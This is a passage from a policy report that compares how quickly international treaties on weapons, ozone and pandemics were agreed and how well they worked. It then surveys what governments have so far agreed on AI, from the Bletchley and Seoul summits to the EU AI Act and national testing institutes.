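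These differences partly explain how each industry viewed inspections. Chemical companies helped to design their inspections and tested them in trial runs. They had reputations to repair, and could show that a plant contained no nerve agent without revealing how it made its products. The main American trade association estimated that its members could lose about $600 million a year in sales if the United States stayed outside the treaty, and it lobbied the Senate for approval. Inspections posed a greater risk to drug companies, whose most valuable secret may be a strain of microbe. An inspector who takes a sample of it could carry away the means of making the product. Drug companies also had less to gain, since the biological convention has no trade penalty for countries that stay outside.

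The chemical treaty was also negotiated at a good time. Gorbachev accepted intrusive inspections in 1987, and Iraq killed thousands of Kurds with gas at Halabja the following year. By 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to destroy most of their stocks, which were old, leaking and of doubtful military value. Negotiations on the biological protocol reached their last stage in 2001, when a new American administration distrusted arms control treaties and was about to leave the treaty limiting missile defences.

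Timing probably explains why governments agreed to so much in 1993 and so little in 2001. It isn't the whole explanation, because the biological negotiators worked in the same favourable climate for most of the 1990s, but they had a harder technical problem and no large industry pushing them to finish.

### What could change within decades

Commercial secrecy looks like the easiest obstacle to reduce. Biological inspectors could use an instrument similar to the blinded ones that chemical inspectors use. It would compare the DNA in a sample with a list of dangerous sequences and reveal only the matches. Engineers would have to make it reliable and companies would have to trust it, but both seem possible within ten or twenty years. It would not help with a pathogen that isn't on the list, or with a laboratory that has a good reason to hold a listed one.

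Companies might also change their minds. Firms that sell synthetic DNA already screen many orders voluntarily, and those that screen lose business to competitors that don't. Requiring every firm to screen would remove that disadvantage. If members also refused to sell equipment to nonmembers, drug companies would have the same reason to want their governments to join as chemical companies had in 1997.

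Relations between the great powers can improve quickly, as they did after 1985, but nobody can plan when. In the meantime, chemical inspectors are taking on some of the work on biological weapons. Toxins such as ricin come from living things and fall under both treaties, and the OPCW's Executive Council agreed in 2026 to strengthen the organisation's capacity to analyse them. This will help to identify a poison after an attack, but it doesn't give anyone the right to inspect a laboratory that works on viruses.

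The small scale of the equipment is becoming a bigger problem for inspectors. Machines that make DNA fit on a bench and are getting cheaper. In August 2026, the chair of the working group told delegates about recent reports that scientists had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature. An inspectorate set up in the 2030s might well detect a state programme as big as the Soviet one, but it would be much less likely to detect a dozen people working in a rented laboratory.

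## How quickly can governments act when they want to?

Governments that want an agreement can finish one in months. In July 1963, American, Soviet and British negotiators took less than two weeks to settle a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and it entered into force that October. But India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, had in 1954 already called for a halt to testing. The nuclear powers had spent years arguing about inspectors for underground tests, and they reached agreement by leaving those tests out of the ban.

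Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, the usual example of fast action, thirteen years after the first warning about the ozone layer.

### From a warning to the Montreal Protocol

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, could destroy the ozone layer. This layer absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground, so they last long enough to drift into the stratosphere. There, ultraviolet light breaks off chlorine atoms, each of which can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules because the reactions don't use it up.

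The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, and a few other countries did the same. Progress then slowed. Producers called the theory that CFCs deplete the ozone layer unproven, and DuPont, the largest producer, stopped looking for substitutes around 1980. United Nations talks began in 1982 and led to the Vienna Convention of March 1985, which organised research but didn't limit any chemical.

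Two months later, British scientists reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third. Talks on limiting CFCs opened in December 1986 and ended with the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. Governments signed it before they had proof that CFCs caused the Antarctic hole; the research flights that provided the proof were still under way. They agreed to freeze CFC consumption at its 1986 level from mid-1989 and to halve it over the following ten years. The Protocol took effect on 1 January 1989.

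### How members tightened it

Halving CFC use would not have saved the ozone layer, because the gases stay in the air for decades and chlorine would have kept building up. The Montreal Protocol succeeded because its members could tighten it quickly, and they began doing so almost at once.

For a chemical already on the Montreal Protocol's list, members can change the limit through an "adjustment". If they can't reach consensus, a two-thirds vote is enough, as long as it includes majorities of both the developed and the developing members. The new limit binds every member six months after formal notice, without ratification. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. Members used both methods in London in June 1990. Their adjustment replaced the halving of CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000, and it took effect in about eight months. Their amendment,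 which added other chemicals, took just over two years. In 1992 they changed the CFC deadline for developed countries from 2000 to 1996.

The Montreal Protocol's trade rules made it expensive to stay out. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year, and later had to stop exporting CFCs to them. The Protocol could take effect only once countries with two-thirds of world consumption had joined, so any country that stayed out lost most of its potential CFC trading partners from the start. Unlike in an arms race, each new member made it less profitable for outsiders to keep making CFCs.

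Developing countries had done little to cause the problem, and many of their people were about to buy their first refrigerator. These countries got ten extra years to meet the limits, and from 1991 a fund paid the added cost of switching to other chemicals. Its first three-year budget was $160 million, rising to $240 million if China and India joined the treaty. Both had joined by 1992.

The Montreal Protocol's expert panels report to members at least every four years on the ozone layer and on which substitutes work. The panels include scientists, economists and engineers, many from companies that used CFCs. Their reports allowed members to tighten a limit when a replacement was nearly ready.

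The replacements also gave the leading producers a reason to support the treaty. DuPont restarted its research and supported international limits in 1986. CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of its revenue, and it was well placed to sell the more expensive substitutes once nobody could undercut them with CFCs. This is the hardest part of the Protocol to copy, because a company whose whole business is advanced AI would have nothing similar to switch to.

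Some of the substitutes, called hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), don't harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases, so members agreed in 2016 to phase them down as well. That change needed an amendment, which 164 parties have ratified, according to *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* and a related bulletin, both from WMO, the UN weather agency. WMO expects the amendment to avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by the end of the century.

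### The ozone layer today

Countries have phased out nearly 99 percent of the banned ozone-depleting substances, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). The World Meteorological Organization, citing the last full scientific assessment, published in 2022, says ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The full text of the next assessment was due at the end of 2026, according to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

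If these dates hold, the Antarctic ozone layer will recover 92 years after Molina and Rowland's warning. Governments took 13 of those years to agree on a treaty, and the gases need most of the rest to break down. If a technology does lasting damage, people can live with the results for generations even after a prompt treaty.

The Protocol also leaves a gap by exempting ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw material for other products. Negotiators allowed this because they assumed that only 0.5 percent would escape and that this use would shrink. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western et al., 2026) shows that both assumptions were wrong. Down To Earth reports that about 3.6 percent now escapes and that use rose by 163 percent between 2000 and 2024. Together, these figures imply roughly 19 times the emissions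 that a 0.5 percent leak and constant use would have produced.

The study estimates that this could delay recovery at middle latitudes by about seven years, to around 2073. Even without the delay, the study's date would be around 2066, much later than the WMO's date of 2040 for most of the world. This is probably because the study tracks the level of harmful chemicals, while the WMO tracks ozone itself.

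The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to the trend. CIRES's *NOAA, NASA rank 2026 ozone hole among 10 largest on record* (2026) reports that the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring because of an unusually strong polar vortex. A year earlier, the hole had been the fifth smallest since 1992. The 2026 hole measured 10.5 million square miles at its widest. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) quotes the scientist Paul Newman as saying that it could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if the air had contained as much of the ozone-depleting chemicals as in 2000.

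### How scientists caught the CFC-11 cheats

Scientists also caught a serious violation of the Protocol without entering a factory. Countries reported no production of CFC-11, a gas used to make foam, after 2010. Its concentration in the air should have kept falling steadily, as old foam and refrigerators had less left to leak. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and his colleagues reported that the fall had slowed by about half since 2012, and estimated that somebody was releasing an extra 13,000 tonnes a year. Concentrations had risen in the northern hemisphere relative to the southern, so the source had to be in the north, and air samples from Hawaii pointed to eastern Asia.

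Campaigners from the Environmental Investigation Agency then found Chinese foam makers who admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper. In 2019 another team used measurements from South Korea and Japan, along with wind models, to trace roughly half or more of the global increase in emissions to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Chinese officials cracked down on illegal producers and users, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen close to their earlier level.

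The cheating on CFC-11 went on for about six years before scientists exposed it, and it largely stopped within a year or two after that. China could act more easily because the violators were companies hiding from their own government as well as from other countries. Scientists could detect the cheating because CFC-11 escapes into the air and stays there for about fifty years. The same method would not work for a warhead in a bunker or a vial of anthrax, which leaves no such trace.

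### The Pandemic Agreement

The World Health Organization (WHO) declared Covid-19 an international emergency in January 2020. In December 2021 its members decided to negotiate a pandemic treaty, and they began talks in February 2022. They missed a deadline in 2024 but adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, a little over three years after they started. The text covers prevention, research and supplies, and gives the WHO no power to order lockdowns or vaccinations.

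At the end of 2026, no country could yet sign the WHO pandemic agreement. Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* explains that members must first finish an annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing. Under this system, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, and in return get fair access to the vaccines, tests and medicines that companies develop from them. The main agreement sets a target for participating manufacturers to make 20 percent of their pandemic products available to the WHO, at least half of that as donations.

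Richer countries want scientists and companies to be able to obtain the sequences anonymously. But Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* points out that anonymous users can't be made to share the vaccines they develop using the sequences. Developing countries would then be giving up their only leverage. However, companies began designing Covid-19 vaccines within days of the virus's sequence appearing online, and requiring every user to sign a contract could slow that down.

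In September 2026, negotiators were still working on the definition of a "pathogen with pandemic potential". Some delegations saw no reason to rush, given the stakes (Ramakrishnan, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026). In November, a French ambassador, Anne-Claire Amprou, joined the leadership of the talks (Cullinan, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, 2026). Members then recommitted to finishing the annex in time for the World Health Assembly of May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

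The Pandemic Agreement would still need 60 ratifications, the same number as the High Seas Treaty, which took 27 months to reach that number. At that pace, if the annex were adopted in May 2027, the agreement would enter into force around September 2029, nearly ten years after the first cases of Covid-19.

The same governments finished another reform much faster. In June 2024 they amended the International Health Regulations, existing binding rules on disease outbreaks, to add a new level of alert for pandemics, among other changes. The amendments took effect in September 2025 for every member that hadn't objected, much as aviation standards do. The United States rejected them but could not delay them for other countries. The comparison is imperfect because the amendments were less ambitious than the treaty. Still, ratification of the treaty alone could easily take longer than the 15 months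 the amendments took to come into effect.

### Eight agreements compared

The table gives dates for eight agreements that went into operation. The last column gives the number of years from the first prominent warning or proposal until the first inspection took place or the first limit took effect.

| Agreement | First warning or proposal | Signed or adopted | In force | First working inspection or limit | Years in total |
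|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Coal and Steel Community | 1950 | 1951 | 1952 | 1953 | 3 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1968 | 1972 | 1975 | 1975 (a ban without inspectors) | 7 |
| Partial nuclear test ban | 1954 | 1963 | 1963 | 1963 | 9 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1958 | 1968 | 1970 | 1972 | 14 |
| Montreal Protocol | 1974 | 1987 | 1989 | 1989 | 15 |
| International Atomic Energy Agency | 1944 | 1956 | 1957 | 1962 | 18 |
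| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1968 | 1993 | 1997 | 1997 | 29 |
| Kyoto Protocol on climate change | 1979 | 1997 | 2005 | 2008 | 29 |

The median time from the first warning to entry into force is 14.5 years. The median is 11 years from the first warning to signature, and 2 years from signature to entry into force. So governments that don't yet want an agreement or can't agree on its terms cause much more of the delay than lawyers and parliaments do.

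The three agreements that rely on international inspectors took 14, 18 and 29 years. For anyone who wants level three on the ladder of control, those figures are probably a better guide than the overall median. The Coal and Steel Community is the exception, reaching level four in three years, but it had only six members, all allies.

Other starting dates would also be reasonable. The row for the atomic agency starts with Niels Bohr's appeal to Churchill and Roosevelt. If it started with Eisenhower's 1953 speech, the total would be 9 years and the table's median would fall to 11.5. The climate row begins with the first World Climate Conference, though some scientists had warned about carbon dioxide decades earlier.

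A more serious problem is that the table includes only successes. The Atomic Development Authority proposed in 1946 was never created, governments abandoned the inspection protocol for biological weapons in 2001, and the full nuclear test ban is still not in force after 30 years. Counting these three as taking longer than any of the successes raises the median to 18 years. If there were as many failures as successes, the median for the successes would be a poor guide to a new proposal's prospects. Nobody has a complete list of failures, because many proposals are abandoned before anyone writes a draft.

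### Does it take a catastrophe?

The legal scholar Simon Chesterman thinks good arguments rarely produce big reforms. In *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026), he writes that major change in the institutions of global order "requires crisis". The League of Nations followed the First World War, the United Nations followed the Second, and the International Atomic Energy Agency followed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. He accepts that governments acted swiftly on the Montreal Protocol, but contrasts it with climate change, where they still struggle to act even though scientists largely agree on the problem.

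The eight agreements in the table partly support his claim. Three came after a catastrophe that clearly influenced them. The Second World War led to the Coal and Steel Community, the atomic bombings led to the International Atomic Energy Agency, and Iraq's gassing of Kurdish civilians in 1988 helped advance the chemical weapons talks. Two more followed a scare. The partial test ban came nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, and the Montreal Protocol came two years after the discovery of the ozone hole. But no comparable disaster prompted the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention or the Kyoto Protocol.

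"Requires" is therefore too strong for treaties on a single subject. Chesterman may be right about larger institutions such as the United Nations, but there have been so few that the claim is hard to test. The claim is also less bleak if a scare is enough, because a scare can happen without anyone dying.

Catastrophes often fail to produce reform. Governments never created the Atomic Development Authority that was proposed after the bombing of Hiroshima. In the autumn of 2001, months after the American government had rejected inspections for biological weapons, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. The government still didn't accept inspections. Covid-19 killed millions of people, and the resulting treaty isn't yet open for signature.

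A better explanation is that a crisis helps when governments already have powers and procedures they can use. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the London institute Chatham House, examines how a crisis could lead to coordination on AI. It concludes that crises speed up the use of existing legal powers, forums and emergency procedures but "rarely create them from scratch". That fits the two pandemic reforms, since the amendments used existing rules and the treaty did not.

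It also means people can prepare. Chatham House recommends writing agreements in advance, ready for governments to use when the politics change, and points out that the HFC amendment to the Montreal Protocol was fully drafted years ahead. In *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (July 2026), Chesterman and Hall call for an international AI agency now. This fits Chesterman's view of history if governments can design the agency before a crisis, even if they give it real powers only afterwards.

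A draft treaty still won't help if the main powers have no reason to sign it. Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, gives the example of the naval arms race, which continued after the First World War even though everyone could see it was wasteful. In his account, governments agreed to limit their fleets only in 1922, when Britain could no longer afford the race and the United States had little need for more ships. Even a catastrophe as large as the war did not bring about a treaty until the two countries' finances and needs changed.

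Relying on a catastrophe to prompt action is also risky with the most dangerous technologies. The ozone hole was an early warning that left time to act, but an engineered pandemic or an AI system that nobody could control might not leave enough people or working governments to respond.

### Would this be soon enough for AI?

Forecasts for advanced AI vary so much that the same treaty could arrive in plenty of time or much too late. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the expert panel's median date for artificial general intelligence is 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100.

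The two dates are for different things. OpenAI's date is its goal for a system that does research, and the company benefits when investors believe it. The institute's panel estimated when AI would meet a much more demanding standard, outperforming the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. AI could become dangerous well before then. The panel's median also leaves a large chance that AI will meet the standard earlier.

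The next table shows how many of the eight agreements were quick enough to have a limit or inspection working by each date. The second column counts from the end of 2026, and the third counts from May 2023, when OpenAI's founders called for an international inspectorate. The middle two dates are only for illustration.

| Deadline | Quick enough, starting at the end of 2026 | Quick enough, starting in May 2023 |
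|---|---|---|
| March 2028 | 0 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Start of 2035 | 2 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Start of 2040 | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Start of 2050 | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

If the expert panel is right, ordinary diplomacy could well be fast enough. An agreement started now that took the median time would be working around mid-2041, though an AI treaty as slow as the chemical one would miss 2050 by about six years. If the deadline is in the early 2030s, a treaty that takes decades would come too late, and only two of the eight agreements were quick enough. One of those had six friendly members, and the other had no inspectors and the Soviet Union cheated on it.

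To meet a deadline as close as March 2028, governments would need something other than a normal global treaty. In the quickest precedents, they acted through a body that already had legal power. The Security Council passed its resolution on keeping weapons of mass destruction from terrorists about seven months after President Bush proposed it, and the members of the Montreal Protocol brought their 1990 adjustment into force in eight months. The Security Council is the only international body with comparable powers to limit AI, and the United States and China can each veto its resolutions.

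The partial test ban of 1963 is a useful model because three governments took it from opening talks to entry into force in under three months. They could move that fast partly because each side could already detect the banned explosions from outside the other's territory. Governments that wanted an equally quick agreement on AI would have to limit it to activities they could already monitor, or accept the risk of missing some cheating while they developed better monitoring.

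## Do international agreements change what states do?

Even a timely agreement is useless if states would have behaved the same way without it. Researchers have published a few hundred statistical studies of whether treaties change behaviour, and the largest review of them found clear results only for trade and finance. The studies offer much less evidence about weapons treaties. Most of the studies are also hard to interpret because states choose which treaties to join.

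### Why perfect compliance can mean nothing

Suppose a treaty bans an activity that 60 of the world's 100 states never planned to pursue. Those 60 join, while the other 40 stay out and carry on. Every member complies and no outsider does, but the treaty hasn't changed what any state does. The table compares this treaty with two that do change behavior.

| Who joins | Members that comply | Outsiders that comply | All states that comply | Effect of the treaty |
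|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the 60 willing states | 60 of 60 (100%) | 0 of 40 | 60 | 0 |
| The 60, plus 10 that change their behaviour | 70 of 70 (100%) | 0 of 30 | 70 | +10 |
| The 60, plus 20 that change and 10 that cheat | 80 of 90 (89%) | 0 of 10 | 80 | +20 |

The treaty with the worst compliance record does the most good, but recognizing this requires knowing that 60 states would have complied anyway. Nobody can observe that number, so researchers have to estimate it, and much of the argument about treaties is over how to estimate it.

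This is the selection problem, and its best-known statement is *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, by Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996). They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has hurt the local orchestras. She counts wrong notes at concerts in her district and in a better-funded one, finds few in either, and decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. But her orchestras may have switched to easier music. Governments can likewise keep compliance high by signing undemanding treaties.

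### Why states keep their promises

Downs and his colleagues were answering a group of scholars they called the managerial school, whose leading members were Abram and Antonia Chayes. Realists had dominated the study of international relations since the Second World War and pushed research on compliance to the margins, as Simmons (1998) recounts in *Compliance with International Agreements*. The managerial scholars revived that research and found that states mostly keep their agreements, and that punishment has little to do with it. When a state falls short, the usual reasons are a vague text, a lack of money or skilled officials, or economic changes it can't control. The remedy, in their view, is help, openness and better ways to settle disputes. Sanctions are expensive, and only major powers can impose them alone, mostly on weaker countries.

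Zaelke and Higdon (2006), in *The Role of Compliance in the Rule of Law, Good Governance*, sort theories of why states comply with international agreements into two kinds. Under a "logic of consequences", a government weighs what it would gain and lose by complying, while under a "logic of appropriateness", it does what it thinks a state in its position ought to do. They think policies that draw on both logics work better than policies that rely on only one.

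The managerial account fits aviation safety well, since a country that fails an audit often just lacks trained inspectors. But it doesn't fit the Soviet biological weapons programme, which had plenty of skilled staff and which the Biological Weapons Convention plainly forbade.

Downs and colleagues agree that states generally comply with treaties, but they argue that this is because most treaties are shallow, meaning that they ask states to do little they wouldn't have done anyway. They illustrate this with a model in which two countries start with 100 percent tariffs and agree to cut them. If one cheats, the other goes back to high tariffs for a while. To sustain a 5 percent cut, each side needs to threaten only two periods of punishment. Deeper cuts need longer punishments because they increase the temptation to cheat faster than they increase the value of cooperating. Even a threat to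 retaliate forever can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent.

The exact figures depend on the chosen payoffs, but the pattern matches the race game, where a bigger prize for winning required better inspection. If the pattern holds generally, states' record of keeping easy treaties without enforcement can't show that they would keep a hard one.

### The argument over a currency rule

Two research teams debated this problem using one rule, Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty. A country that accepts it promises, among other things, to let people buy foreign currency for ordinary payments such as imports. The Fund does not reward countries for accepting or punish them for declining.

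The data cover up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Countries that had accepted the rule restricted such payments in about 26 percent of the years recorded, compared with 76 percent for the others. In 2000, Beth Simmons estimated that acceptance made a country up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions, after accounting for other differences. She thought governments kept the promise because breaking it would damage their reputation with investors.

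Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, objected that the countries that signed had changed their behaviour beforehand. The share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 percent over roughly the four years before signature. The Fund encouraged countries to sign once they had removed their restrictions, so a good record was almost an entry requirement. Von Stein compared this to testing a drug by letting patients decide whether to take it. A government's commitment to open markets might explain both its signature and its behaviour, and no dataset measures that commitment. Her model, which tries to allow for such hidden causes, cut the estimate to 13 points, and she concluded that signing itself did little to constrain governments.

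Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* that the governments that sign a treaty are those that expect to comply, but that signing also makes them try harder to comply when it becomes inconvenient. They also argued that changes made before signature may be effects of the treaty, just as a stock exchange's rules can lead a company to tidy its accounts before it joins.

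They also had statistical objections. They ran von Stein's model with and without its correction for hidden causes, and the correction lowered the estimate only from 16.4 to 12.9 points for countries whose last restriction was a year earlier. Most of the gap between her estimate and the original came from other choices, such as how to handle time. They then compared countries that signed with similar ones that didn't, and found effects close to the original 27 points.

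Neither side won outright. Matching similar countries accounts only for measured differences, and von Stein's objection concerned unmeasured ones. Her own method depends on strong assumptions about those hidden causes, and Simmons and Hopkins showed that part of it could not give reliable estimates. Good researchers therefore got answers that differed by a factor of two, even for a simple rule with thirty years of data.

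### The largest review

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) is a far broader test, which took ten years. It pools the existing statistical studies of treaties among more than two countries. The team searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records, according to Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. They found 224 studies that measured a treaty's impact, but only 82 gave enough detail to combine. Those 82 covered 53 treaties, out of more than 250,000 in the world.

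Down To Earth's *More harm than good* gives the counts by field. Enforcement here means that the treaty itself provides for a penalty, such as a fine or expulsion.

| Field | Treaties studied | With enforcement | Overall result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade and finance | 20 | 9 | Intended effects |
| Environment | 5 | 2 | No measurable effect |
| Human rights, humanitarian, maritime and security | 28 | 0 | No measurable effect in any of the four |

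Outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only treaty design feature associated with better results. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Poirier and Hoffman conclude in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that, without enforcement, future treaties outside those two fields "are unlikely to be worth their considerable effort."

That conclusion is much stronger than the counts support. If Down To Earth's figures are right, only two of the 33 treaties outside trade and finance had enforcement, and both were environmental. Something other than enforcement could explain why those two looked better. None of the security treaties had enforcement, so the review can't show whether it would help there. But the review's published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, had listed enforcement as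 something to test, so the researchers did not go looking for a pattern afterwards.

Selection affects this finding too. Governments accept penalties more readily when they don't expect to incur any, which would make treaties with penalties look effective. Poirier told Nautilus in *Do International Treaties Work?* that trade and finance treaties worked with or without a penalty clause. A country that breaks a trade agreement risks losing access to its partners' markets, so the text may not need to add much of a penalty. American aviation officials punish weak regulators in a similar way. ICAO's own treaty gives its auditors no such power, so a researcher who coded only the treaty's text would miss this penalty.

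Another limit of the method is that it favours large datasets. To compare child labour with trade flows, the team converted every result to a Z-statistic, usually the estimated effect divided by its standard error. This measures how clearly an effect stands out from chance, so a large effect in a small dataset can easily score lower than a small effect in a large one. Trade studies have an advantage because a study of torture in 150 countries has 150 observations a year, while a study of trade between every pair of those countries has 11,175. A finding of "no measurable effect" may therefore sometimes mean that there was too little data.

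Some of the individual findings are also disputed. The review linked the Convention on the Rights of the Child to more child labour and no improvement in health. But every UN member except the United States has ratified it, which leaves almost no countries for comparison. *Effects of the Convention on the Rights of the Child* notes that Simmons, using a different method, found a weak benefit for measles vaccination and none for another vaccine. Studies of the Convention Against Torture disagree about whether signatories torture less or more.

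Even for trade, the positive average effect comes from estimates that disagree. Campos, Larch and colleagues (2025), in *Does the WTO Promote Trade?*, collected 2,547 estimates from 71 papers on the World Trade Organization and its predecessor, and found that they varied widely in size and even in whether the effect was positive. The averages for foreign investment are more consistent. Drabek and Iwasaki combined 1,099 estimates from 41 studies and found that every type of investment and trade agreement they examined was associated with more foreign investment.

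Poirier and Hoffman also found larger effects when researchers measured them at signature than after ratification or entry into force. They suggest that the negotiations themselves change how governments behave. That may be true, but some governments may also comply in order to join and then backslide. Under the currency rule, countries had the fewest restrictions in the year they signed, because the Fund generally wouldn't accept them otherwise, and the share with restrictions rose somewhat about two years later.

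Large forums did worse than small ones in the review, which would count against global treaties if size were the reason. But the small forums were often economic, so it's hard to separate the effect of size from the effect of subject. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, one of the best performers, grew from 23 members to 128.

### Effects that a comparison of members can miss

Treaties can also change behaviour by giving governments a better legal position at home or in court. When the tobacco company Philip Morris challenged Uruguay's cigarette packaging rules before an international tribunal, Uruguay cited the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty and won. The treaty had no penalty for weak tobacco laws, but *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* calls it "of paramount importance" to Uruguay's defence.

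Non-binding agreements offer less of that protection. Researchers asked officials and other informed people in four rich countries about a WHO code on recruiting foreign health workers. Eleven months after the code was adopted, most said it had not significantly changed policy. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* reports the same result after four years. Interviews are weaker evidence than a comparison with countries outside the code, but the officials responsible for these policies should know whether they changed.

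An agreement can also affect states that never join, as the Montreal Protocol did by shrinking the market for CFCs. In the 100-state example, suppose 70 states have joined and comply, and the treaty also makes the banned activity so unprofitable that 15 of the 30 outsiders give it up. Now 85 states comply, and the treaty's effect is 25 states instead of 10. But the gap in compliance between members and outsiders has shrunk from 100 percentage points to 50, so a researcher who relied on that gap would conclude that the treaty had become less effective.

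One state's decision to join a treaty may also influence others. *Latent influence networks in global environmental politics* models how American ratification of the 1992 climate convention would affect other states, and finds noticeable changes in Russia's chance of joining the same treaty and in Mexico's chance of joining a treaty on desertification. In the model, some countries become less likely to ratify some treaties. This evidence is suggestive at best, because it comes from a statistical model of who tends to follow whom, and joining a treaty is not the same as changing behaviour.

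### What this means for technology agreements

The number of members is a particularly poor measure of a treaty's effect when the treaty covers a powerful technology, because perhaps only a few states have that technology. If four countries out of 190 can build it, a treaty that the other 186 join has 98 percent membership but may not have restrained any country.

It may never be possible to establish statistically how much the main security treaties have achieved. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that the ideal test would compare the real world with one where the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) never existed. Comparing members with non-members is a poor substitute because so few countries are outside the treaty. Security agreements are easier to study when many pairs of countries have signed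 similar ones. *Network Context and the Effectiveness of International Agreements* finds that agreements on matters such as joint exercises and arms sales produce more cooperation when the two partners have many allies in common. Rivals who want to restrain each other's weapons usually have few.

The review's finding on oversight is probably only weak evidence against inspectors, because oversight in many human rights treaties means a committee that reads governments' reports. A nuclear inspector measures plutonium, and can give other governments the evidence they need to act. The finding does support a narrower worry that monitoring achieves little if nobody responds to what it reveals, as in North Korea.

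Better evidence of success would be that the agreement led a government to give up something it wanted, such as a plant it had planned to keep. Even then, it can be hard to tell whether the agreement caused the change. States destroyed large stocks of chemical weapons under verification, but the United States and the Soviet Union had already agreed to get rid of most of their ageing stocks before the Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature.

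Outsiders can also undo part of what members achieve. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* warns that companies selling synthetic DNA without screening their customers could become "safe havens". If 95 of 100 suppliers screen their orders but the most dangerous customers move to the other five, the risk hardly falls. Governments would therefore learn more by sending test orders to suppliers inside and outside the agreement than by counting how many suppliers screen. They would need to start testing before negotiations begin, because some companies and states will change their behaviour in advance, and without earlier records nobody could tell how much of the change was due to the agreement.

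## What have governments agreed on artificial intelligence?

Governments have agreed on many principles for AI, one treaty, and a channel through which the United States and China can warn each other about accidents. No international agreement limits how powerful an AI system may be, and no government has promised to let foreign inspectors into its AI laboratories. The European Union and the United States made the strictest rules, each without needing outside consent.

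| Arrangement | Level on the ladder | Who has to do what |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations from four AI summits, 2023 to 2026 | 1 | No legal duties |
| Network of national AI institutes | 1 | Members compare testing methods if they want to |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | 1 | Experts report, governments talk |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel | 1 | Two governments have promised to talk |
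| Council of Europe convention | 2 | States that ratify it, once at least five have |
| EU AI Act | 2, with some of level 3 | Companies that sell AI in the EU, wherever they are based |
| American chip rule of November 2026 | Off the ladder, since one state imposed it | Suppliers of advanced AI chips that American export law covers |

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most advanced models could do serious or even catastrophic harm. They agreed to keep meeting but did not commit to any specific action on the models.

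At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish their own rules for handling severe risks. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds that each company would choose for itself. No other summit has come as close to limiting the technology, but the promise came from companies rather than governments.

After that, the declarations had less and less to do with danger. Chesterman notes that the 2025 meeting in Paris replaced "AI Safety" with "AI Action", and that many attendees thought it was more like a trade show. About 60 countries signed its declaration, but the United States and Britain refused. India, which hosted the February 2026 meeting, emphasised spreading AI's benefits, and more than 80 countries endorsed the result, including the United States. The number of signatories had roughly tripled in just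 over two years, but Downs and his colleagues would call these agreements shallow.

The institutes that came out of the Bletchley summit have lasted better. Britain and the United States each set one up to test advanced models, and other countries followed. In November 2024 nine countries and the EU formed a network, which China has not joined. In 2025 Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The network also dropped "safety" from its name that December, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

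The British institute still tests models for dangerous abilities under its new name. A bigger weakness than the name change is that it has no legal power to demand a model or stop a release. The United States moved a little further in 2026, when worries about cyberattacks led the Trump administration to provide for government checks on advanced models before release. According to Chesterman, those checks are voluntary and the tests are classified, so other governments can't learn much from them.

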